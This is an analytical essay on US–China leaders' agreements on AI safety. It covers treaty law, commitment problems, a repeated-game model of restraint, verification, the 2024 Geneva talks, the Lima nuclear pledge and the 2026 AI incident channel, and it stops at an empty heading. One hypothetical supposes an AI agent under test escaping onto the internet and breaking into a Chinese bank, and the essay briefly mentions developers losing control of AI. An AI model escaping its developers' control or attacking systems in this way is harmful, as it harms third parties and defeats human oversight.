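# A US–China leaders' agreement on AI safety and what would make it last

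## What a leaders' agreement is and why such promises break

In 2026 US President Donald Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed to hold a government dialogue on advanced artificial intelligence (AI) and to open a direct line for warning each other of serious AI incidents. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Their governments compete over AI and quarrel over trade, computer chips and Taiwan. If two presidents sincerely promise each other to make advanced AI go well, what would keep that promise in force once one of them leaves office or sees an advantage in breaking it?

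### Frontier AI and the dangers both countries share

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can write software, answer chemistry questions and operate a computer, though it wasn't built specifically for any of those tasks. Developers train these models by running an enormous calculation over text and other data on thousands of specialised chips. The computing power this takes, called compute, is one of the few ingredients an outsider might be able to measure. A frontier model may be ordinary two years later, so a promise about frontier AI covers a changing set of systems.

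Some AI disasters would hurt both countries, whichever one caused them. Developers could lose control of a system, so that it pursues goals they did not intend and they cannot correct it or shut it down. Criminals or terrorists could use a stolen or freely downloaded model to attack a power grid or design a pathogen. A military accident could also start a war that neither government wanted, for example if a targeting system misread a radar track, an officer with ninety seconds to decide trusted it and fired, and the other side fired back.

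The temptation to break a promise depends on the danger it is meant to prevent. Neither government gains from a terrorist with a bioweapon, so each has reason to guard its models against theft whatever the other does. Promises to prevent loss of control over AI are harder to keep, because the obvious precautions, such as training the next model more slowly or testing it for longer, also help a rival catch up or pull ahead. Keeping an officer in charge of a decision that a machine could make faster has the same drawback.

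### Understandings, executive agreements and treaties

In international law, any binding agreement between states is a treaty. *International Law and Agreements* (Mulligan 2023), a guide for the US Congress, explains that US practice uses the term only for an agreement that the Senate approves by a two-thirds vote and the president then ratifies. An executive agreement also binds the United States, but the president makes it without that vote. By common estimates, more than 90 percent of US international agreements are executive agreements. Some rest on an act of Congress and some on an earlier treaty, while sole executive agreements rest only on the president's constitutional powers.

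A leaders' understanding creates no legal duty, so only politics holds the two heads of state to what they announce. Such commitments can still matter. Mulligan gives the example of the Helsinki Accords of 1975, in which 35 states made non-binding pledges on borders, human rights and other subjects. *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements* (Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway, 2023) argues that non-binding agreements increasingly overshadow treaties and executive agreements, and that many of the most consequential US agreements of recent years are wholly or largely non-binding.

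In the United States, binding agreements are easier to leave than the word "binding" suggests. A president can withdraw alone from any commitment a president can make alone, including leaders' understandings and sole executive agreements. The Constitution does not address withdrawal from treaties. Presidents and Congress treated it as a shared power in the nineteenth century, but twentieth-century presidents increasingly withdrew on their own, which Mulligan describes as the predominant practice. When members of Congress sued in 1978 to stop President Carter from ending the defence treaty with Taiwan, the Supreme Court had the case dismissed without settling who holds the power. In 2020 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions bind the executive branch, concluded that Congress could not even require 120 days' notice before a withdrawal.

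A binding agreement still has advantages. Hathaway, in *Nonbinding International Agreements*, lists reasons negotiators might want one: even where no court is likely to enforce it, breaking it may damage a state's reputation and bring penalties in return, and the choice of a binding form is itself a signal. A treaty also usually needs votes from both parties, because one party rarely holds the required two thirds of the Senate, and some of the senators who voted for it will still be in office under the next president.

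A president who wanted real limits on military AI might not be free to choose the form of the agreement anyway. A 1961 statute generally bars the executive from obliging the United States to limit its forces or armaments in a "militarily significant manner" without a treaty or further legislation. A cap on AI weapons would very probably count as a limit on armaments, but it is unclear whether a cap on training AI models would.

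China's formal rules for leaving a treaty are stricter than the American ones. The country's law on concluding treaties, the National People's Congress Standing Committee's *中华人民共和国缔结条约程序法* (1990), has that committee of the national legislature decide whether to ratify or abrogate treaties and important agreements, and withdrawal follows the same procedure as entry. Important agreements include political treaties and any agreement that the parties choose to make subject to ratification. Regulations that the State Council, China's cabinet, announced in 2022 also require officials to report treaties touching vital national interests to the Communist Party's Central Committee before concluding them. Since Xi leads the party, these steps probably constrain him much less than an unfriendly Senate constrains an American president. A leaders' understanding with no binding text probably goes through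 none of these steps.

### The commitment problem

No court or police force can make the two governments keep an agreement, whatever form it takes. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) explains why this matters. War is costly, so before any war there should be some settlement that both sides would prefer to fighting. The paper gives two main reasons why rational governments may still fail to reach one. First, each government knows things about its own strength and resolve that the other does not, and has an incentive to bluff about them. The second reason is the commitment problem, in which both sides know of a bargain they prefer to conflict, but it fails because at least one of them would later gain by breaking it.

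Fearon's simplest example has two gunslingers and no sheriff. Both prefer living in peace to an open gunfight, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back at no risk, so neither can credibly promise peace.

The same problem arises when power shifts over time. A state that is growing stronger would like to promise moderation now, while it is still weak enough to fear an attack. But once it is stronger, it can demand more, and its rival will have to give way. If the rival foresees this and expects to lose enough power, relative to the damage a war would do to it, fighting now is rational. This is true even if it never expects an invasion, because it fears the peace it would have to accept later. Fearon points to German worries about Russia's growing army before 1914. Russia might have wished to promise restraint in the Balkans, but such a promise was so plainly unenforceable that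 it was not worth proposing.

In Fearon's argument, the governments act in good faith, understand each other's motives perfectly, and both want to avoid the costs of war. They still distrust each other because their situation gives one of them an incentive to renege. Two presidents could therefore each believe everything the other says about AI and still expect the promise to fail, because each can work out what the other, or the other's successor, could later gain by breaking it.

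Concessions meant to hold a deal together can make this worse. In 1939 Finland refused to cede a few tiny islands that Stalin apparently thought necessary to defend Leningrad. The Finns refused largely because they expected him to use the islands to press for more, and war followed. Advanced chips pose a somewhat similar problem, because any that Washington sold to win Chinese cooperation on AI safety would also add to what China could do if the cooperation ended.

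*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a forum post, applies the argument to a race for superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. It claims that commitment problems contribute to a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state gets there. Fearon was more cautious. In Fearon's model, no peace is self-enforcing once striking first improves a side's chance of victory by more than the two sides' combined costs of fighting. But Fearon did not find leaders reasoning that way even in July 1914, and thought it more plausible that the advantage of moving first makes other disputes harder to settle. Even this milder effect is worrying for AI, because the US and China have many other disputes.

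### When repeated dealing can replace a sheriff

Governments keep many promises that nobody enforces, because they expect to deal with each other again. A state that cheats this year may be worse off in every later year. A small model shows how a few quantities determine whether that prospect is enough to deter cheating.

Suppose each government has agreed to hold back on some risky line of AI development. Let R be what each gets in a year when both hold back, P what each gets in a year when both race, and T what one gets in a year of cheating unnoticed while the other holds back. T is larger than R, which is larger than P. Each year, the other side detects the cheating with probability q, after which both race permanently. A government gives next year d times the weight it gives this year, so it values both equally if d is 1 and ignores the future if d is 0.

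A government that keeps its word gets R every year, and with later years discounted that adds up to R/(1−d). One that cheats gets T now. Next year it either cheats on undetected, with probability 1−q, or gets P from then on. If V is the total value of cheating, then

V = T + d[(1−q)V + qP/(1−d)].

Solving for V and comparing it with R/(1−d) gives the condition for restraint to hold:

dq/(1−d) ≥ (T−R)/(R−P).

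The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat, measured as the extra gain from a year of cheating divided by the yearly loss from ending up in a race. The left-hand side rises with patience and the chance of detection.

The values T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1 are illustrative, since nobody knows what a year of restraint on AI is worth to Washington or Beijing. They make temptation 2/2, or 1. If detection is certain, d has to be at least 0.5, so even a rather impatient government keeps its word. If the yearly chance of detection is only 25 percent, d has to be at least 0.8.

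A patient government might value a reward next year at 0.95 of the same reward this year. But restraint is rewarded next year only if the deal still exists, and deals can also end for reasons unrelated to cheating, such as an election, a tariff fight or a crisis over Taiwan. If the deal has a 75 percent chance of surviving such events each year, it has slightly less than a one-in-three chance of lasting a four-year presidential term. If a political collapse puts both sides back in the race whether or not anyone has cheated, the effective weight on next year is 0.95 × 0.75, or about 0.71. That is enough to pass the test if cheating is certain to be detected, but not if the chance of detection is 25 percent.

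| Yearly chance of detecting a cheat | Lowest d at which restraint holds | At d = 0.95 | At d = 0.71 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.50 | holds | holds |
| 50% | 0.67 | holds | holds |
| 25% | 0.80 | holds | fails |
| 10% | 0.91 | holds | fails |

At 0.95, a yearly detection chance of a little over 5 percent would be enough, but at 0.71 it has to be about 40 percent. An unrelated quarrel can therefore weaken an AI deal well before ending it, because the prospect of a collapse makes cheating more attractive, and the deal then needs much better checking to hold. The model is crude, since it has no false alarms and its governments never forgive. In reality both happen, and a deal in which a false alarm leads to a permanent race would be dangerous to sign.

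A more serious assumption is that a country caught cheating returns to an even race, which may not be true of AI. Suppose that secret work wins a lead that lasts after discovery, so that the cheater gets 5 a year while hidden and 4 a year once exposed, against 3 for keeping its word. It is better off cheating in every year, so neither patience nor a high chance of detection will deter it. Punishment works only if it leaves the cheater worse off than keeping its word would have. The condition above assumes that it does, so that condition no longer applies here.

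The gunslingers are the extreme case of this problem. Fearon notes that repetition cannot rescue their bargain, however far ahead they look, because the one who trusts wrongly may not live to retaliate. An article in War on the Rocks raises a similar doubt about borrowing from nuclear arms control. Some of those agreements rested partly on each side's acceptance of parity and mutual vulnerability, and a race that might end in one country's durable monopoly on AI may offer no comparable basis for restraint. This doubt depends largely on the monopoly lasting. If the loser can copy the winner's methods within months, the lead is just a larger T, and ordinary punishment can still work. Much therefore depends on how soon the other side would notice cheating, compared with how long a decisive lead takes to build.

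### Checking without spying

In theory, better monitoring is a very strong remedy. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, show that if monitoring revealed only whether a state was arming, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. If inspectors could detect any arming immediately, a state that broke the deal would face the same rival, with the same reaction, as it would have without a deal. It would gain no head start from having signed, and it would lose the deal's savings. This partly answers the worry about a decisive lead, but only if inspectors detect the cheating when it starts.

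Inspectors looking for cheating also see other things. In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state might arm and another watches it. A deal has to be transparent enough for the watcher to catch cheating. It also has to keep the inspected state secure, which means the watcher can't learn so much that it would rather attack or build up its own arms than keep the deal. When no level of access meets both requirements, the states make no deal, even though both would like one.

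The transparency requirement resembles the condition for repeated dealing, with the speed of cheating added. In slightly simplified notation, a state refrains from arming in secret if

d[λ + τ(1−λ)]S ≥ dλ(W−V) − k.

Here S is what the two sides save by avoiding arms or conflict, and all of that saving can go to rewarding compliance. The chance that a secret effort succeeds within one period is λ, and τ is the chance that the monitoring side detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. W−V is how much better off a cheat is if it succeeds than if it is caught and punished, and k is the cost of trying. (V meant the value of cheating in the earlier model, but it does not here.) The left-hand side is the reward a cheat expects to lose. The faster a secret effort works and the more it changes the balance of power, the closer the monitoring has to be.

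History fits this rather well. Between the world wars the great powers agreed to limit their large warships without inspections, because a battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and spies could hardly miss it. They failed to limit aircraft and armies. Factories for civilian planes could switch to bombers, so a deal would have needed inspectors, and Britain refused them. The First Lord of the Admiralty, the minister in charge of the navy, worried in 1933 that inspections would reveal the "bareness of the cupboard", since France relied on a British guarantee that Britain was in poor shape to honour. Talks on freezing nuclear missiles failed in 1964, but similar talks led to an agreement in 1972. Coe and Vaynman argue that this was because satellites had by then become good enough for each side to count the other's missiles without sending inspectors.

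In one of their cases, Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but went on obstructing inspectors until the US invasion of 2003. The inspectors needed to enter Saddam Hussein's palaces and question the Special Security Office, which was responsible for both hiding the weapons programmes and protecting Saddam's life. At the time, the United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had reportedly used earlier inspection visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Senior American officials took the obstruction as proof that Saddam was hiding weapons programmes, when he was largely hiding his own security arrangements.

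Training a frontier AI model takes so many chips and so much electricity that, like a battleship, it is hard to conceal. Proposals for checking AI limits therefore tend to start from chips and electricity. But a building full of chips, like an aircraft factory, looks much the same whether its work is civilian or military, such as training a customer-service model or a weapons model. It also holds some of its owner's most valuable secrets. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) describes the general dilemma with dual-use technology, which is that governments want to curb costly military competition without giving up the civilian benefits. As a technology spreads through an economy and its armed forces, inspections can reveal more information unrelated to the deal.

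*Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) argues that small satellites and AI itself can improve the monitoring of an agreement but also make espionage more effective, so transparency brings a larger threat to security. In principle, a neutral third party could remove this trade-off by inspecting both sides and reporting only whether each is complying. But Coe and Vaynman caution that both sides have to trust the inspector to be able and willing to do the job. It is hard to think of a body that Washington and Beijing would both trust inside their most advanced data centres.

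### Five questions for any deal

These arguments give five questions to put to any promise between the two governments, on AI or anything else.

1. **Is the promise specific?** If the two sides have not settled what counts as a breach, there is nothing definite to detect, and each can deny having cheated. "Keep humans involved" could mean that an officer approves every strike or that an officer once approved the software.
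2. **Can each side check it?** The chance of detection has to be high enough, and detection has to come soon enough, without exposing secrets that either side would refuse to show.
3. **Does each side still gain from it?** A deal that suited both governments when they signed can stop suiting one of them as its power grows or as the prize for cheating gets bigger.
4. **Does it survive a change of leader?** A president can drop a leaders' understanding without asking anyone. Its survival then depends on whether the next one has reasons of their own to keep it.
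5. **Is it insulated from other disputes?** Governments often practise linkage, making progress on one issue depend on another. If AI talks stop whenever there is a fight over tariffs, chips or Taiwan, the deal's yearly chance of survival can be no better than the chance of a year without such a fight.

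## The 2024 Geneva talks and the Biden–Xi pledge on nuclear weapons

Before Trump, Joe Biden also agreed with Xi to hold AI talks, when they met on 15 November 2023 at Woodside, a town south of San Francisco. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023) reported in one sentence that the leaders affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced AI and improve its safety "through U.S.-China government talks". *Xi, Biden agree to establish China-U.S. gov't talks on AI* (2023), from China's state news agency Xinhua, reported the agreement without mentioning risks. The Carnegie Endowment (2023), a Washington think tank, called the result modest and noted that the form and substance of the talks were still unclear.

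### One round in Geneva

The talks took six months to arrange, and only one round took place, in Geneva on 14 May 2024. According to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024), officials from the National Security Council and the State Department led the American side. The head of the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side. China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024) noted that, as expected, the meeting produced no decisions or joint statement.

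The Americans came to discuss the most extreme risks. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times, for *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), that the Chinese delegation dismissed worries about runaway AI as academic and soon turned to export controls, the US limits on selling advanced AI chips to China. Beijing's account, which the newsletter Geopolitechs translated, partly supports this. It says the Chinese delegation objected sternly to US restrictions on China's AI industry and asked for the United Nations to lead on global AI rules, but also that both sides described how they see and manage the risks. The Americans also complained about "the misuse of AI, including by the PRC".

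Former officials and analysts in Washington mostly blame the failure on the choice of delegates. McGuire, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, writes that the United States sent leading technical experts and China sent diplomats who complained about chips. McGuire led US–China AI policy on Biden's National Security Council and now works at the Council on Foreign Relations. R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* makes the same criticism of the diplomats. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, concludes that the two sides expected different conversations.

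This account is slightly too simple. The White House's own list of the Chinese delegation includes the science and industry ministries and the internet regulator, as well as diplomats. Who led the delegation probably mattered more. Geopolitechs pointed out that Beijing had put its North America department in charge rather than its arms control department. Officials responsible for the whole relationship with Washington would naturally treat AI as one part of a larger dispute.

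It is harder to say whether the Chinese delegation meant what it said about runaway AI. Jake Sullivan, who was Biden's national security adviser, thinks it largely did. He told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials were more interested in using AI across their economy, and found the idea of losing control of AI abstract. But he also thought they saw any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the talks, doubts that China was uninterested in human-level AI or unaware of its risks. He thinks China was behind because it lacked computing power, not by choice.

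The two explanations lead to much the same result. A government that is behind has reason to resist a limit at the frontier whether or not it believes in the danger, because the limit may lock in its rival's lead. Beijing could still have had reasons to attend that didn't require an agreement. Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment told the South China Morning Post (2024) that it hoped to gain insight and influence from such discussions, and to look like a responsible power.

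Washington would not offer what Beijing wanted either. Singer recalls that in 2024 the United States rejected "chips for safety", which would have eased export controls in return for Chinese safety commitments. That was prudent, because China could have kept the chips and dropped the commitments. But without that trade, the Americans could offer little beyond reducing a risk that their Chinese counterparts called academic.

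That August, Sullivan and China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, agreed to hold a second round "at an appropriate time", in the Chinese wording reproduced in Pekingnology's *Readouts of Wang Yi*. It did not take place before Biden left office in January 2025. Sullivan urged Trump's incoming team to take up the dialogue but found them uninterested. In September 2026, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University wrote in *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设* that the last official AI dialogue between the two countries was still the one in May 2024. Scholars kept talking through an unofficial channel between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua. Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) attributes the channel's survival more to mutual interest than to trust.

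The change of president ended the official talks, but they were already in trouble. A week after the Geneva meeting, RSIS (2024), a school of international studies in Singapore, warned that the two governments could not fully separate AI from the rest of their relationship. Biden left office eight months after the first round, which was enough time for a second if both sides had strongly wanted one.

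Singer thought the obstacle had shrunk by May 2026 because China was investing more in AI safety. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, for example, had developed its own tests for extreme risks, and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark said the results resembled Anthropic's. That would help with the disagreement about danger but would not settle the one about chips.

### The sentence agreed in Lima

The other AI commitment of the Biden years took longer than many people expected. Before the Woodside summit, the press reported that Biden and Xi were about to promise to keep AI out of the control of nuclear weapons. One expert told Breaking Defense, a defence news site, that "even the craziest dictator can probably agree" to that, but Xi did not agree to it at Woodside. Table.Media's *AI dialogue* (2024) reported that, at the time of the Geneva round, Washington was urging China to join a declaration on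 AI and nuclear weapons. Later that year, China declined to back a text on the subject at a conference in Seoul.

On 16 November 2024 the two presidents met for the last time, in Lima, Peru. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) says they affirmed the need for humans to stay in control of "the decision to use nuclear weapons". The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024) uses "stressed" instead of "affirmed", but the rest of the clause is identical in English. Neither sentence mentions AI, although both appear in a paragraph about AI. *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, does mention it, describing human control "instead of AI".

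The US account and China's first account differed on the other AI commitments. According to Washington, the leaders agreed to address the risks of AI systems and to develop military AI in a "prudent and responsible" way. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' first account omitted both points, perhaps only for brevity. About three and a half hours later, the ministry published *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), which included both. The presidents signed no common text, so anyone who wanted to hold China to the commitment on military AI would have to cite the second Chinese account.

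Nobody has explained publicly why Beijing changed its mind. In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting* (2024), a reporter raised China's refusal in Seoul and asked Sullivan how its position had changed. Sullivan replied only that there had been no agreement at Woodside and there was one now. Renshaw and Hunnicutt reported in *Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms* that Washington had pressed China for months to discuss nuclear arms, and that it was unclear whether the statement would lead to action.

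### What the pledge leaves out

The pledge covers only the final decision to use nuclear weapons. Nuclear forces also depend on command, control and communications systems, which watch for attacks, plan responses, advise leaders and pass on orders. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* describes what could go wrong if AI takes over parts of that work. An AI system may report an attack that isn't happening, because there is little real data to train or test it on. It may also leave less time to deliberate, and officers under pressure may trust its advice because it looks objective.

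Suppose an AI early-warning system misreads satellite images as a missile launch, a second system ranks the possible responses, and a president with six minutes to decide picks the first one. This complies with the pledge because a human made the decision, even though the human contributed very little to it. The pledge also doesn't cover conventional weapons, so it would allow an autonomous conventional strike on a nuclear command post, which might well start a nuclear war.

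Both governments probably prefer the pledge this narrow. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly voted on a broader, non-binding demand for human control and oversight of nuclear command systems as a whole. The vote was 118 in favour and 9 against, with 44 abstentions. The United States voted against and China abstained. The United States, Britain and France objected that the text ignored the potential benefits of AI in these systems, and RSIS describes China's reasoning as similar.

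### A promise that neither side wants to break

The pledge doesn't provide for inspections, exchange of information or a complaints procedure. Compliance would be very hard to check anyway, because governments isolate their nuclear command systems and rarely disclose anything about them. By the standards of most arms control, the lack of verification would be a fatal weakness.

Detecting violations matters less for this pledge because there is so little reason to cheat. A leader who hands the launch decision to a machine gives up personal control over the most important choice a government can make, and gets almost nothing in return. In the earlier model of repeated dealing, a promise that nobody gains by breaking holds even when the chance of detection is zero. The United States had also already bound itself to the same rule in a national security memorandum in October 2024, a month before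 Lima (Nover, *China says no to AI-powered nukes*). There is no sign that China planned to give machines control of the launch decision, though it had resisted publicly ruling that out.

If either government came to fear a surprise attack on its leaders, it might want a system that could launch nuclear retaliation without them. That fear would be greater for the country with fewer weapons. RSIS cited estimates from early 2024 of about 500 Chinese warheads and 3,708 American ones. China's arsenal was growing quickly, which should reduce its fear. But if a future leader of either country did want automatic retaliation, the pledge would give the other side no way to find out.

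### After Biden

When a reporter in Lima asked whether Trump would carry out the agreement, Sullivan said the Biden administration had received no assurances. Since January 2025, neither government appears to have publicly withdrawn the pledge or clearly renewed it in the Lima wording. The lack of a withdrawal is weak evidence that the pledge will last, because keeping it has required no action.

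Other American positions on military AI changed with the president. In 2024 the United States voted for a UN resolution on AI in the military domain. In November 2025 it voted against a similar one, warning of "centralized control over a critical technology", as Klare (2025) reported in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. It also voted against the resolution on nuclear command systems. That vote was not a rejection of the Lima pledge, because the resolution demanded much more, but the resolution also urged nuclear powers to publish national policies affirming human control.

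Xi returned to the general idea in September 2026, calling for AI to remain "always under human control" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *‘Always under human control’*). A statement on military AI followed two months later, according to Bessent, whose account Lawder and Chiacu reported. If Bessent described it accurately, the statement would cover nuclear decisions by implication.

### Whether it is a precedent

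Sullivan told reporters in Lima that nobody was about to hand nuclear weapons to AI. He saw a risk that two nuclear powers with advanced AI might prove unable to agree on "basically anything" in either field, so he wanted the two governments to "start somewhere" and build from there. In 2026, he called the pledge "a breaking of the seal". Two AI industry sources told the Los Angeles Times that insiders were advising the Trump administration to seek narrow deals on specific risks, modeled on the nuclear pledge, instead of one sweeping agreement.

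McGuire also thinks the pledge was sensible and important, but considers nuclear weapons "a class of one", the only military capability for which both governments would willingly forgo the advantages of AI. McGuire thinks agreements on AI safety would be harder still, because they would probably constrain China's AI development while it is trying to catch up. McGuire adds that Chinese military strategists have described arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and that China's leaders never went through anything like the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. Washington and Moscow signed their first hotline agreement and a partial ban on nuclear tests within a year of that crisis.

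The "class of one" claim is probably too strong. If Bessent's account is right, Trump and Xi have since agreed to keep humans involved in military AI decisions generally, although a promise that vague may also constrain them little. McGuire's underlying point is harder to answer. When two governments keep a promise they have no wish to break, we learn very little about whether they would keep one that required sacrifice, such as a limit on training more capable models.

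The precedent is more useful for dangers that both governments already want to prevent, such as bioterrorism. McGuire accepts that cooperation on bioterrorism will eventually be necessary. A narrow promise to guard the most dangerous models against theft would fit the Lima approach fairly well, but it would require more from both governments than Lima did, because someone would have to pay for the security and decide which models needed it.

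## The Trump–Xi understandings on AI in 2026

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026 and discussed AI each time. Both governments published the same commitments only after the September meeting. The May promise comes from the Chinese account, and the November promise on military AI comes from the American account. How much the two presidents appear to have promised each other therefore depends partly on which account one accepts.

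### Beijing in May

Trump visited China from 13 to 15 May, the first US president to go there since 2017. *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (White House, 2026) lists the results. China would buy 200 Boeing aircraft and at least $17 billion of American farm products a year. The leaders chartered a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment, through which the two governments would manage trade and investment, and agreed that Iran could not have a nuclear weapon. The list is detailed enough to include poultry imports, but it doesn't mention AI.

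It came out on 17 May. Two days later, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun answered a question about AI at a daily briefing. He said the two leaders had held "constructive exchanges" on AI and agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue about it, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Guo talked about promoting AI and improving its governance, but he did not name any particular danger or say when officials would meet or who would lead them.

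It is not clear why Washington left this out. An agreement to talk may have seemed out of place in a fact sheet aimed at "American Workers, Farmers, and Industry." Trump also opposed new limits on AI and may not have wanted to advertise talks about its risks. The White House announced the same dialogue four months later, so the omission doesn't mean that Beijing invented the agreement.

*Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), published by a Fudan University centre in Shanghai ten days after the visit, credited the meeting with making the two countries' handling of AI more pragmatic. But the summer seems to have passed without an official round of talks. When Xiao Qian of Tsinghua wrote in September, the most recent round was still the one in Geneva in 2024.

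### New York and Washington in September

Officials who handle trade took the next step. On 20 September, Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met Chinese vice premier He Lifeng and trade negotiator Li Chenggang at JPMorgan's headquarters in Manhattan. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that Bessent proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to be national security events. He presented this as a communication channel rather than anything like a treaty. He told reporters that it was very important to move "from opaque to more transparency" between the world's two leading AI powers.

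Greer said that export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment were not part of the talks. The Chinese delegation had kept returning to this subject in Geneva, and Washington had now ruled it out in advance. Li called the talks "not bad". Beijing confirmed that the two sides had discussed AI but did not respond publicly to Bessent's proposal, which it accepted less than a week later.

The change of negotiators makes the AI talks less likely to lapse from neglect, as they did after Geneva, because Bessent and He meet regularly and have access to their presidents. But the same four people were also negotiating tariffs and rare earths. If a trade dispute stops them meeting, there may be nobody else to continue the AI talks.

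Xi's state visit to Washington ran from 23 to 25 September. The White House published its fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late on the last night. Xinhua published the Chinese list, *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), about ten hours later. AI is the seventh of its eight items. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reproduced the American wording, so it can be compared closely with the Chinese text.

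| Subject | White House | Xinhua |
|---|---|---|
| Status of the dialogue | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Its name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Its purpose | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to SI" | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
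| Incident channel | The countries "agreed to establish" one for "SI incidents" | The countries "agree to establish" one for "AI incidents" |
| Name for the technology | Both leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" | No such item |

The sentences match so closely that officials almost certainly negotiated them together. This makes September's commitments harder to dispute than most of those Biden obtained. If one government denied having agreed to an incident channel, the other could point to the first government's own published text.

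Both texts refer to the "next" exchange, which implies an earlier one. Neither identifies it, though the Manhattan talks are the most likely candidate. The purpose is modest, since exchanging views on risks does not commit either country to reducing them. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) described a summit without major breakthroughs, though analysts valued its working groups as a way to stop disputes from escalating.

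The difference over the name is odder. Trump thinks the word "artificial" makes intelligence sound "fake". On 29 September he signed an executive order replacing the term, which the White House announced in *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). American officials now write "SI" for what everyone else calls AI, including ordinary systems. Researchers have long reserved "superintelligence" for AI far beyond human ability, and in that sense there may never have been an "SI incident". Washington clearly doesn't use the term that way, and the matching sentences suggest that both governments have the same systems in mind. But someone may have to interpret the text in a crisis, so it would be better without a term that has two meanings.

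The White House announced that both leaders had agreed to the new name for AI, but Beijing did not list this among the outcomes and still writes "AI". Perhaps Xi was being polite and Trump's staff took it for agreement. The name itself matters little, but the discrepancy is a reason for care with any other promise by Xi that only American officials have reported, including the one on military AI.

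### How the incident channel is meant to work

The basic idea is that when something goes seriously wrong with an AI system, one government tells the other directly rather than leaving it to find out and guess. Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that the wider dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" (ChinaTechNews, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

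Suppose an AI agent that an American company is testing gets onto the internet and starts breaking into a Chinese bank's computers. Investigators in Beijing trace the attack to an American data centre and have to decide whether the US government ordered it. American officials could quickly call to explain what had happened, say how to block the agent and report when the company had shut it down. They would have good reason to call, because staying silent would risk retaliation for an attack their government never ordered. A promise to give this kind of warning can therefore last even with no one to enforce it.

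Beijing would still have to believe the caller. A government that had ordered the attack would also say it was an accident, so the message alone proves little. Technical evidence would help, such as the agent's logs or a sample of its code, but sharing it may expose how the model works and what it can do. Coe and Vaynman found the same difficulty with weapons inspections.

Other incidents give a government much less reason to call. If a Chinese laboratory lost control of a model inside its own data centre and regained it two days later, Washington would learn from an alert that the laboratory had a powerful model and poor safeguards. Beijing would lose very little by staying silent. If someone stole a model from an American company, Washington might suspect Chinese intelligence and be very reluctant to warn Beijing. The channel will probably work best for accidents that spill across the border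 and worst for the early warnings from which both sides would learn the most.

Neither government has published rules for deciding which of these cases count. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what notice each side would give. Bessent's proposal in New York set national security as the threshold, but the September texts refer only to "incidents". A deliberate cyberattack carried out with AI may or may not count. According to a Nikkei report that Stanciuc cites, the American side had planned to raise such attacks and the misuse of AI agents in the talks, and to ask laboratories in both countries to share information about threats.

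Governments don't build most frontier models, so a company usually learns of an incident first. If it fears for its reputation or share price, it may delay telling its government. Unless companies have a duty to report incidents to their own government, a promise to alert the other country through the channel covers only the incidents officials happen to know about.

Neither government has said who will staff the line, either. To help during a fast-moving attack, it would need an office that answers at any hour and can reach engineers, rather than a diplomat who reads messages in the morning. It is also unclear what a government must do after receiving an alert. It might have to reply or promise not to retaliate while both sides investigate, or it might have no obligations. Berkowitz noted that some people have compared the channel to the Cold War's "red telephone", but installing a line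 is easier than settling who answers it and what they must do.

The line may not exist yet. More than six weeks after the Washington summit, Bessent still described it as something the two sides had agreed to establish. Neither government appears to have announced its opening or a first test call. The two militaries are negotiating a separate memorandum on crisis communication, which Xinhua mentioned below the eight outcomes and did not connect with AI.

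### Shenzhen and the promise on military AI

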